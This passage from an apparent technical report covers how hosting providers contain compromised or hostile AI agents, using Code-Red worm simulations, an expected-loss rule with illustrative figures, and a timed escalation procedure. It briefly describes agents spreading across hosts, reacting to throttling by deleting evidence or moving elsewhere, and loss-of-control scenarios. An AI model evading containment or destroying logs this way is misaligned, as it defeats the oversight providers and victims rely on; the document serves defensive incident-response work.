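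Two US site-blocking bills introduced in September 2026 differ on whether the operator of a wrongly blocked site can be compensated. Under the DEFEND IP Act, the operator could ask the court to change the order but would get no compensation. The American Copyright Protection Act would provide up to $250,000 if the rights holder caused the error. That would give rights holders a reason to check who else uses an address before they ask anyone to block it.

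## Choosing how fast and how hard to act

A provider has to choose a containment measure before it knows whether an alert is true. Simulations of computer worms show the harm that delay causes when an attack spreads.

### How soon defenders had to stop a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. In July 2001 a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly and widely defenders would have had to act to contain it.

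Their model comes from epidemiology. If i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i), \qquad \beta = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

Here r is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 is the number of IPv4 addresses. β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others at the start of the outbreak. For Code-Red, r was about 10 and N was 360,000, so an infected machine took about 20 minutes to infect another.

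The researchers compared two defences. Address blacklisting blocks infected machines one at a time, each after a delay. Content filtering recognises the worm's traffic and blocks it from any machine. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, while filtering could take up to two hours. These limits come from the simulations with worse outcomes, because a worm that happens to find victims early spreads much faster than average.

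Blacklisting had to react within the time an infected machine needed to find a victim, because a machine blocked sooner than that infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. A filter doesn't have to keep up with individual infections, since it can block every copy of the worm using a single description of its traffic.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. If each infected machine tried 100 addresses per second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18, to limit infections to 10%. At 1,000 addresses per second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

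These figures all assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues put filters at the edges of only 75% of customer networks, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines, even with a two-hour reaction time. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those companies. But for a worm that tried 100 addresses per second, even filters at the 100 largest could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly the providers reacted, because they missed about 0.3% of the routes between networks.

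### What carries over to agents

If an agent is spreading, the provider should compare its own reaction time with the time the agent takes to gain another foothold, such as a machine, an account or a working key. Throttling doesn't remove the agent, but it can help by slowing the spread. Moore and colleagues estimated that throttling every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, though its growth would still be exponential. In their model, if a worm spread ten times slower than Code-Red, a defender using blacklisting would have more than three hours to react instead of 20 minutes.

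The advantage of filtering suggests that a provider should look for something all copies of the agent need. Revoking a shared key or removing a shared command channel can stop many copies at once. However, filtering loses its advantage against a worm that changes its form with every copy, and an agent can write different code for each victim. The provider may therefore have to cut off what the copies share and also isolate them one by one.

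A compromise can also keep growing by spreading between providers, even if it would die out at each one alone. For example, if each foothold at either of two hosts leads to 0.6 new footholds at the same host and 0.5 at the other, it leads to 1.1 in total, which is enough to sustain growth. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example with two groups of agents. Spread between the groups raises the growth factor to 1.092, and isolating the agents and protecting their stored state lowers it to 0.381.

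The comparison with Code-Red is limited because the worm guessed addresses at random, while an agent can read documentation, follow leaked keys and choose its targets. An agent may also need only one foothold. In the experiments where agents went from a leaked key to stolen data in about a minute, hardly any response would have been fast enough, and only limits already in place could have helped.

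### An expected-loss rule

A provider can compare measures by estimating how much harm to expect from each until someone confirms or dismisses the alert. For a measure a, the expected loss is

$$L(a) = p(1-e)ht + [n + (1-p)m]t + (1-p)k$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the workload is hostile |
| e | Share of the agent's harm that the measure stops |
| h | Harm per hour from a hostile agent if nobody acts |
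| t | Hours until someone confirms or dismisses the alert |
| n | Harm per hour that the measure does to co-tenants |
| m | Harm per hour that it does to the tenant if the workload is innocent |
| k | Lasting loss to an innocent tenant, such as lost customers or data |

The rule adds together the harm a hostile agent still does despite the measure and the harm the measure itself causes. Harm to co-tenants counts in full whatever the value of p, because they are innocent whether or not the agent is hostile.

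The next table uses illustrative figures in dollars, with h = 1,000 and t = 2. Nobody has measured these values, and a provider would have to replace them with its own.

| Measure | e | n | m | k | Loss if p = 0.3 | Loss if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Throttling | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | 0 | **268** | 724 |
| Isolation | 0.95 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 345 | **135** |
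| Suspension | 0.98 | 0 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,252 | 356 |
| Shared-address block | 0.9 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 1,340 | 1,220 |

For isolation at p = 0.3, the remaining harm from the agent is 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 2 = 30. The expected harm to an innocent tenant is 0.7 × 200 × 2 = 280 during the isolation, plus a lasting loss of 0.7 × 50 = 35. The total expected harm is 345.

With these figures, throttling is better than doing nothing once the probability of hostility exceeds about 3%. Isolation becomes the best choice at about 37%, and suspension only at about 98%, because suspension stops slightly more harm than isolation but does far more damage to an innocent tenant.

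Blocking the shared address is worse than isolating the machine at every probability. Someone outside the provider may not be able to isolate the machine, though. If they can only block the address or do nothing, blocking is better when the probability is above about 64%.

### Testing the rule

The provider rarely knows p, but it can use the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be real as a first estimate. In the earlier detection example, about one alert in six was real, which favours throttling. A second, unrelated signal raised that share to about three in four, which favours isolation.

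If the provider knows only that p is between 20% and 60%, it can compare the possible mistakes. Throttling costs 256 more than isolation if p is really 60%, while isolation costs 188 more than throttling if p is really 20%. Isolation is therefore the safer choice in this example, but a high enough m would reverse that.

The formula also has the flaw of counting harm to the tenant only if the workload is innocent, when the owner of a compromised agent is often innocent too. If m applies whether or not the agent is hostile, isolation doesn't become the best choice until p reaches about 55%, and suspension never does. The provider should use this version unless it has evidence that the owner intended the attack.

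It also assumes that the agent does the same amount of harm every hour. If harm starts at a rate of $1,000 an hour and that rate doubles every hour, a two-hour delay costs about $4,300 instead of $2,000. For a spreading agent, the provider should use the total harm it expects over the whole delay.

**Catastrophic harm.** A small chance of a huge loss can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a hostile agent has a 1% chance of causing $5 million in damage within the two hours, and each measure reduces this risk by the same percentage as it reduces other harm. Even if p is 5%, the expected loss is $2,600 for doing nothing, $1,078 for throttling and $558 for isolation. The real advantage of isolation is probably larger, because one destructive command can get through a rate limit.

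Such small probabilities are mostly guesses, and some harm has no sensible price. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) describes a scale from the security organisation OWASP that rates an incident by its worst score in any of five categories, so low scores elsewhere don't offset one critical effect. A provider could similarly isolate a workload on any credible sign of danger to life, without doing the calculation. It would first have to check whether isolation could also endanger someone, for example by disconnecting a clinic's alarm system.

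Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers much larger disasters, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For the most severe, his framework includes shutting down power, and he accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent human extinction or a similar outcome. A hosting company has neither the authority nor the information to make that choice, so it should isolate what it hosts and contact the government.

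**Harm to outsiders.** Most of h falls on people who don't pay the provider. If the provider counted only 5% of it but all the harm to its own customers, it would still choose throttling at p = 0.9, although isolation would be much better overall. A provider can also act too harshly. If it ignores m and k because its contracts protect it from paying for a wrongful suspension, suspension looks best at any probability.

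Victims may have no quick way to repair the damage. Reid and colleagues note that once an action or a data transfer crosses into another organisation, the sender can't reverse it alone, and disputes can be resolved only as fast as people or legal processes allow. The provider should therefore count outside harm in full. It would help if someone set the standard values in advance, since an employee facing an angry customer may be tempted to change them.

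A hostile agent may notice throttling and respond by deleting evidence, moving to another host or sending its most valuable data first. If these reactions reduce the share of harm that throttling stops from 60% to 20%, isolation becomes the better choice once the probability that the agent is compromised reaches about 21%, instead of 37%.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For adversaries, he recommends authorised measures that escalate in steps and stay in force until the threat is gone. A provider often can't tell whether it is dealing with an accident or an adversary, and each step may warn an adversary about the next one. If there are signs that the agent is reacting, the provider should prepare several measures and apply them together.

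The provider should also check more than the workload that set off the alert. *Airlock* (2026), a proposed system for controlling groups of agents, points out that stopping only the flagged agent misses other agents that have already read its output.

### Which decisions can be automatic

Automation is most useful when nobody can review an alert soon. The table shows, with the same illustrative figures, how sure a provider should be before taking a stronger step without waiting for a person.

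| Time until a person can decide | Isolate instead of throttling if p exceeds | Suspend instead of isolating if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 52% | 99.6% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 98% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 95% |

If a person can decide within 15 minutes, automatic isolation prevents little extra harm but can still cause a lasting loss to an innocent tenant. A provider with fast reviewers should therefore automate less than one without them. Few detectors are reliable enough to justify automatic suspension, and the lockouts of Railway and Raisup show the risk of relying on it.

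Human review also has limits. Microsoft warns that a gap in an AI system's safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. A person can't watch every machine, either. The best measures to automate are those that affect only one workload and that staff can reverse within minutes.

This is close to the test in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies. It recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, requiring human approval where a mistake would do serious harm, and setting rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The agencies wrote the guidance for companies that build or run agents, but a host can apply the same test to its own containment measures.

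Too much automatic blocking can make customers less safe. Matsuoka warns that if a control blocks most legitimate work, people will disable it, bypass it or give it broad exceptions. In one study he cites, a sandbox stopped an agent worm completely, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had it switched on. This is a good argument for a mild measure that is on by default and rarely interrupts anyone.

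### A timed procedure

The following procedure starts with measures that do little harm if the alert is false. The times are suggestions that a provider should adjust after trying them in drills.

| Time after the alert | Measure | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Throttle the workload and stop the account from creating machines or keys | Automatic, after one credible signal | After 2 hours without a new signal |
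| 5 minutes | Isolate the smallest unit that contains the agent | Automatic if two unrelated signals agree and the unit runs no registered essential service; otherwise a person | When a person releases it; the system calls a second person after 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Confirm, narrow or lift the measures, and telephone the tenant | Person on call | Next review within 4 hours |
| 1 hour | Restrict exposed keys, isolate related workloads and warn other hosts | Person on call, with the tenant if possible | After 24 hours unless a person renews it |
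| Only if isolation fails | Suspend the account | Two people | After 24 hours unless both renew it |
| Only if narrower blocks fail | Block a shared address for all tenants | Two people | After 1 hour unless both renew it |
| After any appeal | Terminate the account | Someone who did not handle the incident | Permanent |

The person on call can act sooner than the table specifies. If a thief is spending thousands of dollars an hour with a stolen key, nobody should wait an hour to restrict the key. The provider should also skip steps if the agent is clearly reacting or the danger is severe.

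Throttling can end automatically because the provider will receive new signals if the agent resumes its suspicious activity. Only a person can end isolation, so the provider calls in a second person when the timer runs out. Otherwise, a forgotten alert could leave an innocent tenant offline all weekend.

Suppose that at 21:00 on a Friday, flow records show the software company's agent trying to log in to other people's servers. The provider throttles the agent's machine by 21:01. At 21:03 someone uses one of the account's keys from a new network, and this second signal leads the system to isolate the machine. By 21:15 one of the provider's employees has called the company. The clinics' booking site has stayed online because it runs on another machine.

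If the agent shared a machine with the booking site, and the company had registered that site as essential, the system would only throttle the machine until an employee decided what to do at 21:15. If the agent was hostile, those 12 extra minutes would cost outsiders about $70 more than immediate isolation, by the illustrative figures. That is probably worth accepting to avoid automatically shutting down the clinics' bookings.

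For every step, the provider should record:

- the time in UTC and the signals that led to the decision;
- its estimate of p and the other measures it considered;
- the exact change it made, who or what made it, and when it ends;
- any copies of evidence, with their checksums;
- when it contacted the tenant, and what the tenant said;
- whether the alert turned out to be true, and what harm the measure did.

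The agent must not be able to change this log. ASD recommends keeping agents in isolated areas without write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log. Over time, the recorded outcomes would also give the provider better estimates of p, m and k than its first guesses.

Before the provider restores access in stages, Matsuoka recommends checking the access rules and running tests, as well as replacing credentials.

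### A small host without night staff

A small host may have nobody awake between 22:00 and 08:00. This hardly changes the choice between throttling and isolation, but a mistake costs much more because it lasts all night. Using the illustrative figures and a p of 50%, isolating a machine for ten hours has an expected loss of $1,275. If someone decides within half an hour, the loss falls to about $88, so paying an employee $200 to answer a night call would be worthwhile.

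A few small hosts could share a night rota. The person on duty would need only enough access to each company's systems to isolate a machine, release it and telephone the tenant. Suspension and account closure could wait until morning.

Hosts could also let tenants choose in advance, when renting a machine, what happens if its agent is compromised at night. The host could either isolate the machine or keep it online with a short list of allowed connections. A clinic might choose the second option for its booking site, while a researcher might accept losing a test machine until morning. The host should still be able to override the choice when an agent is doing serious harm.

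AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026) is a checklist for someone who may be alone at 3 a.m. and know nothing about machine learning. It puts harm to people first, then irreversible loss of data, money and reputation. The user writes down when they became aware of the incident and revokes the agent's credentials. The checklist is an early version that names no author, so it is weak evidence of good practice. But its order is sensible, and it is short enough to follow when tired.

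An AI model could help at night, but it shouldn't make the final decision on harsh measures. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk copies, security alerts and scan results from ten compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed every problem on any machine. The tests date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

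A model could still summarise the logs and draft the message to the tenant. ASD (2026) advises organisations that use agents for cyber defence to begin with low-risk tasks and keep human approval for high-impact actions. A small host could follow this advice by letting the model recommend isolation and having the person on call decide. Any model that analyses attack logs should have no network access or credentials.

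If the tenant doesn't answer the phone, the host needs a default response. Two unrelated signals of compromise could justify isolating an ordinary machine until morning. If the machine runs a registered essential service, the host could instead allow only the connections that the tenant listed in advance. This is riskier than full isolation, but it lets a service such as a clinic's keep running.

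### How published guidance compares

Most of the recent incident-response guidance is for organisations that run their own agents. It recommends many of the same measures but differs on what to do first.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists forensic copying before containment. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says containment should be reversible and prioritize stopping ongoing harm. Pausing a virtual machine largely avoids the need to choose between preserving evidence and stopping harm. A company that can't pause the machine should usually stop serious harm first.

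| Guidance | Early measures | What a host would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Copy evidence, limit rates, isolate components, disable the agent's tools | Pause the machine before copying if harm is continuing |
| ASD | Restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Use network limits, since the tenant controls most permissions |
| *SoK* | Revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues, copy sandboxes | Ask other companies to revoke their own credentials |
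| Matsuoka | Revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, make shared storage read-only, isolate machines | Limit the storage change to the affected tenant |
| AI Investigations | Assess the harm, note the time, revoke credentials | Block traffic first if the host can't revoke the key |

Matsuoka's measures don't depend on knowing the cause, so they suit a host that can't read the agent's reasoning. Some other proposals need access that hosts rarely have. *AIR* (2026), for example, builds detection, containment and recovery into the loop that runs the agent. This could help a tenant respond before the host notices, but the host doesn't control that software, and an attacker who has taken over the machine may be able to switch it off.

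Meghnagi and colleagues come closest to the narrow approach a host needs. They recommend a separate set of graduated measures for each AI system, so that responders can remove an agent's access to one service within minutes instead of shutting down the whole application. They also warn that at least four parties within a company could naturally be responsible for an AI incident, and that nobody responds if their roles are unclear. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer does it.

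Both recommend practising before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests discussion exercises every quarter, as well as technical drills that measure response times. A host could isolate a test machine at an unannounced hour and time how long staff take to notice, reach the tenant and restore the service. The drill would give the host a measured value for t and a better idea of how much harm a mistaken isolation would do.
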